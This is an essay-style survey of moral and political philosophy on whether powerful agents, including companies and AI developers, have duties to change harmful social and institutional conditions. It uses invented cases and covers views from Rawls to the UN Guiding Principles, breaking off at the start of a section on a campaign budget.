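# Duties of powerful actors to change social and institutional conditions

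## The principle and what it leaves open

Laws, organisations, markets, norms and incentives make up the social and institutional conditions in which people act. Some of these conditions do serious harm or treat people unjustly, and some agents (people, companies, governments) have the power to change them. The capacity principle is the claim that agents able to change a harmful or unjust social condition effectively have a duty to do so. In schematic form:

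> If agent A can effectively change condition C, and C is seriously harmful or unjust, then A has a duty to change C.

Versions of this idea appear across moral and political philosophy. *The Capacity to Aid* (Ballivian 2019) quotes a closely related one, the political philosopher David Miller's "capacity principle" that each agent should be responsible for putting a bad situation right according to its capacity to do so. *When Does ‘Can’ imply ‘Ought’?* discusses the broader assistance principle, which holds that anyone who can fulfil important interests without too great a sacrifice has a moral duty to do so. The standard illustration is Peter Singer's case of a passer-by who can save a drowning toddler, and philosophers have applied the same reasoning to global poverty, climate change and humanitarian intervention.

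Power is only one possible ground for such a duty. *The agents of justice* (Hickey, Meijers and colleagues, 2021) lists it alongside an agent's official role, its contribution to a past injustice, the benefits it draws from one, and its membership of a group. The dispute over whether power alone is enough concerns the principle's justification. But even people who accept the principle do not yet know what it requires anyone to do.

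### Working within institutions and changing them

The drowning toddler example is a poor guide to the capacity principle in one respect. It involves rescuing one child, whereas the principle concerns changing the conditions that put children in danger, for example by fencing the pond.

An employer can meet the duty to pay her workers fairly on her own and right away, within the existing labour market. If she helps to bring about a minimum wage law, she changes the terms on which every firm in the country hires. But bringing about the law also depends on legislators, voters and rival firms, so she could do everything right and still fail.

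John Rawls's natural duty of justice includes both kinds of demand. People must support and comply with just institutions that exist, and they must help to establish just arrangements that do not exist yet. Rawls called the duty "natural" because people have it whether or not they agreed to it. Valentini (2021), in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, gives an example of how much the two demands can differ. If a society is unjust because it taxes the well off too lightly, justice requires them to campaign for a different tax law, not to give money to the poor privately while leaving the law as it is. Giving may still be a duty of beneficence, she adds, but then the poor have no right to demand it. Hickey and colleagues draw a similar distinction between citizens who pay their taxes honestly and citizens who also protest until the government closes the loopholes.

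Meeting one duty does not excuse breaching the other. A firm that lobbies for a wage law while underpaying its own staff has met its duty to help change social conditions but still breached its duty to its staff.

### Four blanks

The schematic principle leaves open which agent A must act, which condition C that agent must change, what the agent must do to change it, and how much of a burden the agent must bear. Nobody can comply with the principle until someone specifies these.

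Several agents can often change the same condition, so *When Does ‘Can’ imply ‘Ought’?* splits the assistance principle in two. Well-placed agents are sufficiently capable of helping at an acceptable burden, and there may be many of them. The best-placed agent is the one whose help would do at least as well as anyone else's, counting the burdens on both helper and helped, and its duty is stronger. Singling out one agent is useful because if everyone on a beach jumps in after a drowning child, they get in each other's way and more people drown. But the best-placed agent can be hard to identify, because capacity includes both how effective the help would be and how much it would burden the helper. Ballivian reports Miller's worry that the most effective helper may not be the one who would bear the smallest burden. The strongest swimmer on the beach, for example, may have a weak heart.

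The condition that an agent is supposed to change, the target condition, is no easier to identify from the harm alone. Low pay in a town might come from the lack of a wage law, a single dominant employer, or a bus timetable that keeps people from taking jobs elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* recommends first analysing why agents are failing to do their part, then using that to work out what needs to happen and who should do it. According to the entry, the answer is likely to include ideologies, cultural practices and social norms as well as political institutions.

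The principle also leaves open how to act. Someone who wants a better law can vote, fund a party or an activist group, strike, or break the law in protest. Valentini mentions all of these but sets aside the questions of which to choose and how to calculate each person's share. That is reasonable given her purposes, but a citizen trying to comply needs both answers. Caney (2016), in *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World*, doubts that the first question has a general answer, because the best course of action differs from person to person. Students can press their university to sell its shares in fossil fuel companies, lawyers can bring climate cases, and a respected member of a community hostile to climate policy can change minds that an outsider cannot.

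*When Does ‘Can’ imply ‘Ought’?* proposes an unusually exact test for cost. A duty can arise only if the expected benefits to the agent and the person helped at least equal the expected costs to both. Costs to the person helped count because a clumsy rescuer may, for example, give a drowning child concussion. This standard is severe unless the agent's own losses are given extra weight, since the agent might have to give up nearly as much as the other person gains. The paper softens it in two ways. First, some losses, such as the loss of the agent's basic civil rights, can make an act too costly whatever its benefits. Second, the agent may count the total cost of all the similar duties it would have to fulfil. If Peter alone can reach a hundred drowning children, and rescuing more than ten would give him severe hypothermia, he must rescue ten. This second limit matters a good deal for powerful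 agents because they meet the principle's conditions in many cases.

A further question is who should pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia article separates who should cut emissions from who should bear the expense, since developing countries might have to adopt clean technology while richer ones pay for it.

### When a duty is determinate

A duty is determinate if it is specific enough for us to tell which acts fulfil it and which breach it. For example, "Pay every worker at least £13 an hour from 1 April" is determinate, but "Do something about low pay" is not. A duty can be indeterminate for different reasons, which call for different remedies.

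Sometimes an agent lacks the facts to tell whether the principle applies to it, because it cannot estimate its chance of success. *When Does ‘Can’ imply ‘Ought’?* sets no fixed threshold for that chance. The required chance depends on the stakes, so someone might have a duty to fire a rocket at an asteroid about to kill everyone even if the rocket will probably miss. In principle, more evidence can reduce this kind of uncertainty.

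Evidence alone cannot settle disagreements about values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites figures from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change showing that humanity would have a 33% chance of keeping warming within 1.5°C if it emitted 840 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a 66% chance if it emitted 420 billion. A government that knows both figures must still decide how much risk is acceptable before it can determine how much the world may emit. Caney makes the same point about choosing a response to other people's failures. He lists six possible responses, from settling for a weaker target to changing the incentives that others face, and says that an agent needs some normative theory to choose between them.

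The remaining possibility is that the duty itself allows latitude. Philosophers since Immanuel Kant have distinguished perfect duties, such as keeping a particular promise, from imperfect duties, such as helping others. An imperfect duty requires the agent to pursue an end but leaves some choice of how, when and how much. In *Judgment, Latitude, and Kant’s Distinction between Perfect and Imperfect Duties*, Dunn argues that the two differ in content, because a perfect duty describes a type of act, while an imperfect duty gives only an end and the agent has to select the type of act.

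Kant's readers still dispute how much choice this leaves. Jens Timmermann and Pauline Kleingeld defend the "rigorist" reading, on which an agent may pass up a chance to help only when another moral consideration limits the duty. *Kant on Imperfect Duties* (Galvin 2025) defends the "latitudinal" reading, on which the agent may sometimes pass it up for an ordinary interest of its own. The difference would matter to a company with an imperfect duty to improve the conditions around it. If the rigorists are right, directors who turn down a useful reform to protect their profit margin need a competing duty to justify the refusal. If Galvin is right, they may not need one, provided that the company does enough at other times. Both sides agree that a policy of never helping is a breach, so an outsider can sometimes establish that an agent has failed in an imperfect duty, though seldom from a single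 refusal.

A duty can be determinate even if it leaves the agent a choice. If two measures would work equally well and the agent can carry out only one, it may choose either, but it breaches the duty if it does neither.

### Duties that other duties can outweigh, and duties about other people's duties

Most of the duties under discussion are pro tanto, meaning that they count in favour of an act but other duties can outweigh them. Even a very specific duty can be pro tanto. For example, a medical emergency on the way outweighs a promise to meet a friend at noon. *When Does ‘Can’ imply ‘Ought’?* concludes that a well-placed agent must act "in the absence of defeaters", and that only a strong defeater will excuse the best-placed agent. On that account, excessive cost prevents a duty from arising rather than outweighing it. Caney argues that even people who want separate principles for climate,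 trade and health must treat each set as pro tanto, since honouring one will sometimes mean compromising another.

Many of the duties that the capacity principle generates are also second-order, meaning that they are duties to get others to meet their own duties or to enable them to. Paying a fair wage is a first-order duty, while working for a law that makes other employers pay one is second-order. The philosopher Onora O'Neill drew the distinction, and Caney applied it to climate change. The Stanford Encyclopedia article describes second-order climate responsibilities as responsibilities to change the social, economic and political environment so that agents comply, for example by introducing a carbon tax or building walkable towns.

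The article adds that such duties include a negative duty not to thwart other people's attempts at reform, and it mentions the lengths to which fossil fuel companies and electric utilities have gone to undermine climate policy. The negative duty tends to be easier to specify. Whether a company has done enough to promote a law is a matter of degree, but there is usually a record of whether it paid for the campaign against the law.

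### A cannery and a road

In an invented case, a fish cannery employs 900 of a town's 6,000 people. The county-owned road past the cannery's gate has no pavement or lights, and in four years drivers have killed three people walking along it to work.

The cannery has money and influence with the county, so the principle seems to give it a duty. But the county has both the ability and the authority to rebuild the road. If officials would act on a complaint, the cannery only has to complain, and anyone else could do the same. If they have ignored complaints for four years, the cannery may be the best placed of the agents who will act, and so has to do more. A bakery with three staff in the cannery's place would probably only have to sign a petition.

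If all three deaths happened just before six in the morning, when the night shift drives home and the day shift walks in, the target condition might be the cannery's own timetable, which it can change by Monday without asking the county. If instead the road is bad because the county funds repairs by traffic count, so that quiet roads always come last, the target might be the funding rule. Changing that rule would take a long political campaign, and most of the benefits would go to people on other roads.

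Which act the cannery chooses matters just as much. It could pay for a pavement, run a minibus, publish the accident figures, lobby the county, or threaten to move away. The threat might well work fastest, but it would use 900 livelihoods as leverage, and the cannery's ability to make the threat does not show that doing so is permissible.

A £300,000 pavement is a modest expense for a firm that makes £5 million a year in profit, but it could close one that makes £200,000. Widening the road might take the front gardens of some of the people it would protect. The town also has a leaking school and no doctor at night, so if the cannery must fix the road because it can, it needs to know what else it must fix.

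Once all four blanks are filled, the principle can produce a specific duty. For example, the cannery must stagger its shifts by the end of the month, put the accident record before the county's next budget meeting, and offer half the price of a pavement up to £150,000. Anyone in the town could check whether it had done so. An engineer can help if nobody knows whether speed or darkness caused the deaths, but she can't settle a disagreement among residents about how much garden a safer walk is worth. If street lights and a minibus would protect people equally well, the cannery may choose between them.

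### From the road to AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are a hard case because all four blanks in the principle are in dispute. The conditions that critics want changed include competition between developers, the law, and the distribution of the wealth that AI produces, all of which also depend on rivals and governments. The companies may also create some of the danger themselves, which would give them duties that do not rest on power alone. *Does Global Business Have a Responsibility to Promote Just Institutions?* (2015) offers a precedent from business ethics. It argues that multinationals must promote well-ordered institutions in host countries that lack them, and derives this from the duty not to cause harm.

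An agent that wants to know its duty, or anyone judging that agent, can take the questions in this order:

1. Does power over a condition create a duty at all, or must the agent have some further connection to the problem?
2. How much difference can the agent actually make?
3. Which law, institution, norm or incentive should it try to change?
4. What is its share, especially when others do nothing?
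5. May it act, given that changing social conditions means exercising power over other people?

The answers affect whether an AI developer must slow down, seek new laws or share its wealth. Where they establish no definite duty, the remaining questions are what others can require of the developer in the meantime and how they could check that it complies.

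## Testing whether power creates a duty

Most philosophers think that power has some bearing on duty, but they differ on how. Power might be the reason an agent has a duty. It might only be a precondition, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Or it might determine how much each agent owes when they all owe something for another reason, such as having helped cause the harm. The capacity principle requires power to be the reason for the duty, but much of the writing that seems to support the principle treats power only as a precondition or as a way to divide up duties that have another source.

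An invented case helps to tell the versions apart. A foreign clothing company employs 14,000 people in a country with good labour laws but little enforcement. The labour ministry has nine inspectors and no cars to cover 40,000 workplaces. The company runs its own factories safely. At an independent mill that dyes its cloth, workers handle caustic chemicals without gloves and get burned. At inland brick kilns that have no dealings with the company, foremen lock the workers in at night. The company pays a tenth of the country's taxes, which gives it influence with ministers. Must it try to get the country a working inspectorate? Would a foreign insurer have the same duty if it did no business there but could comfortably pay for two hundred inspectors?

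The insurer is a useful test case because its only connection to the problem is its power to affect it. Anyone who thinks it has the same duty as the clothing company accepts the capacity principle more or less as it stands. Those who disagree are relying on a connection condition, which requires an agent to have some further tie to the problem.

### Rawls, O'Neill and Caney

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argues that everyone has a natural duty of justice. Part of that duty is to help establish just institutions where they don't exist, but only when people can do so at little cost to themselves. Power doesn't create this duty. A night cleaner and a finance minister both have it, but the minister must do more because she can do more at little cost to herself. If the duty extends to companies and across borders, the insurer has it too, since it could pay two hundred inspectors' salaries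 at little cost to itself.

Both extensions are open to doubt. Rawls was writing about persons, and mainly about their own society. For foreign countries he proposed a separate duty of assistance, which well-ordered peoples owe to societies whose circumstances keep them from having decent institutions. Tseung (2014), in *Corporations and Rawlsian Justice*, tries to fit companies into this scheme but concedes that a fairly strict reading would not make them primarily responsible. Tseung therefore treats assistance as part of the transition to justice, where Rawls's ideal theory leaves open who must act and on what grounds. To determine which companies must act, Tseung has to go outside Rawls and borrow David Miller's criteria for assigning responsibility.

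Onora O'Neill's *Agents of Justice* (2001) takes up that question. Primary agents of justice, in her terms, can decide how a society puts principles of justice into practice and can assign tasks to others. Secondary agents contribute mostly by obeying the resulting rules. States are the usual primary agents and companies the usual secondary ones, but O'Neill argues that the division is less clear where a state is weak, and that an agent's duties then depend on what it can actually do. *Corporations and Justice* (Williams 2023) cites her among the theorists who challenged the assumption that only the state can secure justice. On her account, the clothing company can't just obey the law and leave enforcement to the ministry, as it could in a country with inspectors.

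O'Neill, however, does not ask every capable agent to help everyone. Wood (2012), in *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility*, reports O'Neill's view that agents have obligations to all those whose actions they presuppose in their own activity. The clothing company presupposes the work of the dyers and, if it built its factories of local brick, that of the kiln workers too, while the insurer presupposes the work of neither group. Wood finds this test too broad to determine what any single company owes. The brick example suggests why, since the test would give the company obligations even to the people who made its building materials.

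Caney comes closest to the capacity principle. His Power/Responsibility Principle, from *Two Kinds of Climate Justice* (2014), gives second-order responsibilities to agents with the power to compel, induce or help others to do their part against climate change. He starts from the harm that must be prevented and asks who could prevent it, rather than starting from a fair division of the burdens. This reasoning isn't specific to climate change. The mill owner has a first-order duty to hand out gloves and the ministry has one to send inspectors, so whoever can get them to do so has a second-order duty. That includes the insurer if the ministry lacks only money.

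Labour inspection suits this principle because the law already lists the first-order duties. Knowing who could enforce duties is less useful when people disagree about what those duties are and who has them. Another problem is that the insurer could pay for inspectors in thirty other countries, and so could hundreds of other rich companies.

### Capacity as one tie among several

Miller treats capacity as one of several considerations. He calls the special responsibility to put a bad situation right "remedial responsibility", and in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007) he describes six ways an agent can be connected to people who need help. The agent may be morally to blame for their situation, may have brought it about through its own choices without being to blame, or may merely have been a cause of it. It may have benefited from the situation, may have the capacity to put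 it right, or may share a community with the victims. None of these connections always outweighs the others, so when several agents are connected to the victims, one has to judge whose connections are strongest.

In the clothing case, the mill owner is to blame for the burns, and the ministry shares a community with the victims. The clothing company has benefited from cheap dyeing and has the capacity to help. The insurer has only capacity, so the others should be called on first, but that capacity might be enough to give it a duty if everyone with a stronger tie were bankrupt or helpless. People seem to reason roughly this way, but Miller offers no formula for weighing the ties, and two careful judges could easily disagree about whether the company or the ministry should act first.

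For Iris Marion Young, power does not create the duty at all. Her subject was structural injustice, the kind of harm that many people produce together while mostly following accepted rules. On her social connection model, everyone who contributes by their actions to the processes behind such an injustice shares a responsibility to change them. The responsibility looks forward and does not imply blame, and people can discharge it only by acting with others. Four parameters then help each of them to work out what to do:

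- **Power:** how much influence the agent has over the processes that produce the injustice.
- **Privilege:** how much the agent gains from those processes, and so how much it could give up without real hardship.
- **Interest:** whether the agent has a stake in change. Victims usually have the greatest stake, and Young thinks that they share the responsibility too.
- **Collective ability:** whether the agent belongs to a group, such as a union or trade association, that is already organised and can act.

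The clothing company scores highly on power and privilege, and it could work through an exporters' association. The dyers have little power but the strongest interest. Shoppers who buy the clothes also share the responsibility. This is an attractive result, but the parameters show only that a shopper owes less than the company, not whether one letter to the retailer is enough. The insurer owes nothing unless its investments or its policies help to keep the system going.

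Williams thinks Young is too lenient on companies. He argues that companies do business in networks of suppliers, buyers and partners, and that their behaviour converges until the whole network routinely wrongs people outside it. If every clothing brand in the country expects dyed cloth in nine days at the same low price, no single brand looks responsible for the missing gloves. Williams would hold each of them responsible for helping to rectify the injustice, and would apply moral sanctions to those that refuse. His argument is further from the capacity principle than Young's, because a company's responsibility comes from its contribution to the injustice, regardless of its power.

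### A theory of moral progress with no assigned agent

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell argue that people's willingness to extend moral concern beyond their own group depends on their surroundings. Signs of infectious disease, scarcity or hostile outsiders push people towards an exclusive morality, because these meant danger for most of human evolution. Inclusive morality, which they call a "luxury good", spreads only in safe and prosperous conditions, and politicians can undo it merely by persuading people that the old dangers are back.

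In the chapter on moral regression, Buchanan and Powell conclude that those who value greater inclusiveness "should support efforts" to relieve harsh conditions, to stop them from returning and to prevent people from exploiting fear to reverse what societies have gained. This advice applies to anyone who already shares the goal, whether powerful or not. They also take care not to suggest that an elite should guide humanity towards moral progress. They come closest to assigning a duty in a footnote, where they say that people in an environment hostile to inclusive morality may be less to blame for violating it but may still have obligations to try to change that environment. These people will often have little power to do so.

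The chapter on biomedical enhancement has a longer list of reforms, including markets, the rule of law, democratic institutions, vaccination and protection for human rights against propaganda. Its wording is also stronger. Buchanan and Powell write that "we must ensure" that such protections survive, and that we have the practical power to change the relevant conditions. But they don't say who "we" are, and a vaccination programme needs a health ministry, a budget and someone to run it. The opening chapter sorts moral progress into ten types and discusses what counts as an improvement and how it came about. One of its examples is the emperor Caracalla, who extended Roman citizenship in 212, possibly to collect more tax. If so, he brought about moral progress only in a weaker sense, because he didn't act from moral motives.

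Buchanan (2020) makes larger claims about human power in *Précis*, a summary of his follow-up book. He says that if people learn enough about how different environments affect moral thinking, they may be able to design institutions that favour inclusive moralities. He presents this as a great potential freedom, and perhaps the highest expression of human autonomy, but not as a duty.

These passages imply a duty for powerful agents only if combined with the capacity principle. The combination would have some appeal, since the theory provides a list of candidate target conditions, which Rawls and Caney do not. A working inspectorate could plausibly go on the list, as part of the physical and economic security that Buchanan and Powell describe. But the theory does not establish whether the clothing company or the insurer has to pay for one.

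### Avoiding harm and doing good

Writers on business ethics have tried to find a ground for corporate duties that even sceptics accept. In *Does Global Business Have a Responsibility to Promote Just Institutions?*, Nien-hê Hsieh grounds them in the duty not to cause harm. Roughly, the argument is that business predictably injures some people unless inspectors, courts and regulators catch the dangerous cases. Where those institutions don't work, a company that carries on as usual will probably do harm, so a company that chooses to operate there has to help build what is missing. Because Hsieh ties the responsibility to local institutions, the same company could have an extensive duty in one country and none in a neighbouring one.

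A company can often avoid doing harm without reforming anything, which is the weak point of the argument. The clothing company could send its own safety engineers to the mill, find another mill, or leave the country. It would then be harming nobody, but the kiln workers would still be locked in.

Florian Wettstein raised an objection of this kind in his reply, *For Better or For Worse* (2010). He agrees that companies have a duty to promote just institutions but denies that the duty not to harm can support it. He thinks the duty has to be positive, a duty to do good as well as to refrain from harm. He looks for its source in what the political scientist Stephen Kobrin calls "private political authority", the government-like authority that some multinationals now exercise. Wettstein argues that political authority brings political responsibility, and people expect governments to do more than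 avoid harm.

Wettstein is right about the gap. His own argument would cover the kilns only if the company has political authority, and a company with access to ministers does not clearly govern anyone. Readers may wonder whether a company with that much authority should use it or give it up, which is a question about legitimacy. Hsieh's narrower basis for the duty has the practical advantage that an auditor can check whether the company still buys from a mill where workers get burned.

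### Ruggie's objection to leverage

The sharpest dispute over power and duty took place at the United Nations. As Wood recounts, the UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme for companies, began in 2000 to ask its members to uphold ten principles "within their sphere of influence". Diagrams of the sphere usually put the workplace at the centre, surrounded by rings for suppliers, the market, the local community and government. In 2003, draft UN Norms would have given companies obligations of the same general type as those of states to promote and protect human rights within their spheres. The main drafter argued that larger companies have greater responsibility because they have more opportunities to assert influence.

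Governments responded coldly to the Norms, and in 2005 the UN Commission on Human Rights requested a special representative to clarify the standards. John Ruggie took the post. He had been the main drafter of the Global Compact, but he rejected the sphere of influence as a way of defining what companies must do.

Ruggie's main complaint was that "influence" covers both impact and leverage. A company has an impact when its activities or relationships cause harm. It has leverage when it can affect what other agents do through its relationships with them. Ruggie accepted impact as a basis for responsibility but not leverage, because a company may have leverage over agents whose wrongs it did nothing to bring about. He argued that holding the company responsible for those wrongs requires assuming that "can implies ought", whereas the familiar maxim in moral philosophy is that if someone ought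 to do something, then they can.

In York University's *Should a company's ability to influence enjoyment of human rights give rise ...*, a short web article on the episode, Wood recalls that Ruggie also had practical objections. He considered the idea vague, difficult to apply and open to strategic gaming by companies and governments. For example, if a profitable mining company must supply whatever a poor country lacks, the government might have less reason to build clinics. Ruggie worried that large companies in small, poor countries would take on more and more of the government's work, without democratic legitimacy and possibly at the risk of their own survival.

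### Wood's four conditions

Wood concedes much of this. If leverage alone created responsibility, he says, a prosperous Canadian company with no operations, suppliers, shareholders or customers in Cambodia would have to improve the lives of Cambodian children simply because it could, which he finds absurd. He also agrees with the philosopher Tom Sorell that companies can meet many human rights obligations without being rich, and that the risk of abuse depends more on the place and the type of business than on a company's size. He accepts Sorell's further point that if obligations rose and fell with profits, a struggling firm could neglect its workers' safety without blame.

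Sorell concludes that wealth and power are means of meeting responsibilities rather than sources of them. His three points show that companies can have duties without much power, but they don't show that power never adds to a company's duties, which his conclusion requires.

Wood offers rescue as a counterexample. A passer-by who can swim may have a duty to save a drowning baby purely because they are there, but someone who cannot swim has no such duty. One could reply that the baby's need creates the duty and the ability to swim only determines who has it. The practical difference is small, because on either account a person who gains the ability can also gain a duty, even if they did not cause the danger or know the child.

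A general duty for companies can't simply copy the duty to rescue. That duty is too narrow, since it covers only immediate threats to interests such as life and liberty, and routine business seldom involves those. It is also too broad, since it binds any stranger who happens to be there. Wood therefore proposes a trade. If only agents with a prior connection to the problem can have the duty, it becomes reasonable to ask more of them, in less desperate situations and with less certainty of success. He ends up with four conditions:

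1. **A morally significant connection.** The company may have a relationship with the victims or the violators, or the interest at stake may be closely related to its activities, products or services. Either can be enough. An employer has to respond if security forces threaten a long-serving employee over politics that have nothing to do with the firm. A glue manufacturer has some responsibility for children who sniff its glue, though it has never dealt with them. By contrast, a Norwegian oil company in Nigeria need not protest when a court sentences a woman to death by stoning in a state where it has no operations or other ties.
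2. **The ability to improve matters.** An appreciable contribution over a foreseeable period is enough, and the company may make it together with others. Wood uses the case of customers in a bar who watched a rape and did nothing. Even if none of them could have stopped it alone, each could have tried to get the rest to act.
3. **A modest cost.** The company must bear more than a stranger would, and more still if its connection is close, but it need not keep giving until its losses equal the victims' gains.
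4. **A substantial threat to a human right.** Any human right will do. Danger to life makes the responsibility stronger but isn't necessary.

All four are matters of degree, so the responsibility is too. A company is responsible for making a reasonable effort, not for achieving a result, because it does not control what governments or suppliers do. This responsibility can never require a company to close, whereas Wood thinks the duty not to cause harm sometimes can.

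The clothing company has a strong connection to the dyers, who work on its cloth for its supplier. It must press the mill to provide gloves, and probably the ministry too if that would help. The kilns are a harder case. Wood holds that a company has more responsibility for human rights in a country where it operates than in one where it doesn't, and he allows that a company may acquire a connection by paying much of a government's revenue, but it is unclear whether a tenth of the taxes is enough. The insurer has no duty. A company that makes the dangerous product itself, as critics say AI developers do, would easily meet the connection condition.

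Wood also replies to Ruggie's practical objections. He admits that terms such as "significant", "modest" and "substantial" are vague, but companies already work with similar terms in financial disclosure, environmental assessment and negligence law. He thinks that Ruggie overstates the danger of gaming, and that the need for a connection stops companies from becoming substitute governments.

The comparison with negligence is only partly convincing. Courts decide negligence cases, and later defendants can read the decisions, so the meaning of "reasonable care" gets clearer over time. A company that decides for itself whether its connection is significant does not clarify the standard for others. The reply about substitute governments works well for the Canadian company, but Ruggie was worried about a large company in a small, poor country. Such a company will have employees, suppliers, customers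 and tax bills throughout the country, so the connection condition rules out very little, and the limits have to come from cost and ability instead.

### What the UN and ISO adopted

Ruggie presented his final Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in March 2011, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them that June. The Principles distinguish three situations. A company that causes a violation must stop or prevent it. A company that contributes to one must end its contribution and use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm. A company that has done neither, but whose operations, products or services are "directly linked" to the violation through a business relationship, must seek to prevent or reduce it. It should use any leverage it has or, if it has none, look for ways to get some, for example by joining with other firms. If it can't get any, it should consider ending the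 relationship, after weighing the harm its departure might do.

Wood reads the rule about direct links as a modest acceptance of his view, since it gives a company responsibilities for harm it has not contributed to. But a directly linked company with no leverage still has to try to acquire some, which suggests that the link creates the duty and leverage is how the company meets it. This second reading is much closer to Sorell's position. On either reading, the Guiding Principles require a connection to the harm and reject the capacity principle.

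Wood's other criticism is stronger. The Guiding Principles do not define a direct link, and they may leave out suppliers two or three steps away, as well as political and social relationships. The clothing company is clearly linked to the mill. If the company has also pushed the mill's prices so low that the mill cuts spending on gloves, the company has contributed to the burns and has the stricter duty. It has no responsibility for the kilns.

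Meanwhile, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, was writing ISO 26000, a voluntary guide to social responsibility. About 450 representatives of business, labour, governments and other groups took part. Under one passage in the early drafts, quoted in York University's article, the responsibility for exercising influence generally "increases with the ability to influence". Ruggie objected by letter in November 2009, and the drafting group's leaders rewrote the main passages in consultation with his team. Under the version ISO published in 2010, an organisation need not always use its influence "purely because it has the ability to do so".

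The rewriting of ISO 26000 was not thorough. A passage on labour practices still links a high level of influence with a high level of responsibility to use it, and other clauses urge organisations to promote human rights and encourage good public policy. People who argue that influence creates responsibility and people who deny it could therefore both quote the standard accurately.

### Where the verdicts differ

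| Version | What creates the duty | Must the clothing company work for a national inspectorate? | Must the insurer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls | Everyone's duty to help establish just institutions | Yes at little cost, if the duty extends to companies | Yes, if it also crosses borders |
| O'Neill | Obligations to those on whose activity the agent relies, allocated by capability | Yes, as far as it is able | No |
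| Caney | Power to get others to meet their duties | Yes | Yes |
| Miller | The strongest of several ties, including capacity | Probably, alongside the mill owner and the ministry | Only as a last resort |
| Young | Contribution to a structural injustice | Yes, together with others | No, unless its business contributes |
| Buchanan and Powell | No ground given for powerful agents | No verdict | No verdict |
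| Hsieh | The duty not to cause harm | Yes, while it operates there | No |
| Wettstein | Private political authority | Yes, if it has such authority | No |
| Wood | Connection, ability, modest cost and a substantial threat | Yes for the dyers' sake, doubtful for the kilns | No |
| UN Guiding Principles | Causing, contributing to or being directly linked to harm | Only as a way of dealing with the mill | No |

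The clothing company has some duty on nearly every version, so we can often judge its conduct without settling the theoretical dispute. The theories differ on the insurer. Only Caney's principle, and Rawls's duty if extended twice, would bind it directly, and they would bind every other rich company as well. That counts in favour of a connection condition outside emergencies, because without one the principle gives the insurer no reason to start with this country.

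A strict connection condition, though, would give the most isolated victims the fewest protectors. The kiln workers make nothing for export and have no foreign customers, so hardly any powerful outsider has a connection with them, and their own government has failed them. Miller's treatment seems the most defensible on this point. It requires connected agents to act first and gives everyone else a weaker duty, based on power alone, that becomes more pressing as the connected agents prove unable to help.

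Every "yes" in the table also assumes that the clothing company could get the ministry to set up an inspectorate. Ministers who depend on cheap exports may respond promptly to the company but still not hire inspectors.

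## Estimating what the agent can change

Suppose the clothing company presses the labour ministry for a year, and the ministry then hires fifty inspectors. The company will probably present this as an achievement in its annual report. But if the finance ministry had already promised a foreign lender that it would pay for fifty inspectors, the company's pressure made no difference to the hiring.

An agent's efficacy is the difference its act makes to the chance or extent of a change, compared with what would have happened without the act. For a change that either happens or doesn't:

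> Efficacy = P(change if the agent acts) − P(change if the agent does not act)

For a change that comes in degrees, such as the number of inspectors or the year they start work, one compares expected amounts instead.

Wealth, size and fame are poor measures of efficacy, but people tend to use them because they are easier to observe. A retailer with $80 billion in annual sales has no efficacy over a bill that already has the votes to pass. A famous singer who endorses a bill may reduce support for it in districts where voters dislike her, which would make her efficacy negative. A little-known committee clerk may decide whether the bill gets a hearing before the session ends. Money pays for advertisements and staff, but their effect on the result depends on how close the decision is and who else is trying to influence it.

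### Feasible for whom?

Political philosophers have mostly studied a neighbouring idea, feasibility. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, proposed two tests in 2012. The binary test rules out anything that conflicts with a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or physics. For example, no government can give every citizen more than the average income. The scalar test ranks the remaining options by how likely the agent is to succeed if it tries, given soft constraints such as the economy, existing institutions and culture. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, writes the scalar version as a conditional probability:

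> Scalar feasibility of an outcome = P(outcome | the agent's best action)

The best action is the agent's option that is most likely to bring about the outcome. Other people's reluctance makes an outcome less feasible, but the agent's own reluctance does not. In Lawford-Smith's example, Kim Jong-un could easily let North Koreans emigrate, but Australia could not easily take them in, because Kim would first have to lift the restrictions on leaving. Similarly, a company director who says that a reform is not feasible may be right that she can't bring it about, if the rest of the board would outvote her, but wrong that the company can't, since it could carry out the reform if the board chose to.

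Feasibility is how likely an outcome is if the agent tries to bring it about, while efficacy is how much the attempt raises that likelihood. A bill with a 95% chance of passing is highly feasible for anyone who writes a letter supporting it, though the letter makes almost no difference. A campaign that raises a bill's chances from 1% to 6% has more efficacy than one that raises them from 90% to 92%, even though the first bill will probably still fail. An agent that chose its causes by feasibility alone would spend much of its money on bills that were likely to pass without its help.

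In *Justice and Feasibility*, Gilabert (2017) also warns against setting a cutoff on the scale. His example is a group of strikers deciding whether to ask for a 10% or 20% raise. They could win either, but they are much less likely to win 20%. Workers in severe poverty have good reason to ask for 10%, while better-off workers can more reasonably take the risk of asking for 20%.

Groups are harder to assess than single agents. If a vineyard's grapes will rot unless someone picks them this week, one person can't save the harvest, but a fruit pickers' union can. Lawford-Smith therefore counts a group as an agent, but only if it has a procedure for deciding and coordinating what its members do. Unconnected people who could pick the grapes together don't qualify.

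Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, shows what goes wrong without a restriction of this kind. Suppose everyone on Earth who can touch their own nose must do so next Tuesday. If they all tried, nearly all would succeed, so a test that assumes everyone tries would count this as highly feasible. The same test would rank universal kindness above reform of UN peacekeeping as a route to world peace. Stemplowska explains that the test goes wrong because most people would have no way of knowing they were needed. She therefore requires that the people involved be able to find out what to do, and that some conceivable incentive would get them to do it.

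When someone says that "the industry" could fix a problem, it matters whether the industry can make decisions as a group. Thirty clothing brands might together be able to get the ministry to hire inspectors, though none of them could do so alone. If they have an exporters' association that can make decisions, the association has the power. If they have never met, no existing agent has it, but one brand may still be able to call a meeting, and how much it can change then depends on how many others are likely to come. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, adds that the resources needed vary by agent. A US senator can make a health bill more likely to pass by voting for it, whereas a group of volunteers would first have to persuade voters and politicians.

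### A $50 million campaign

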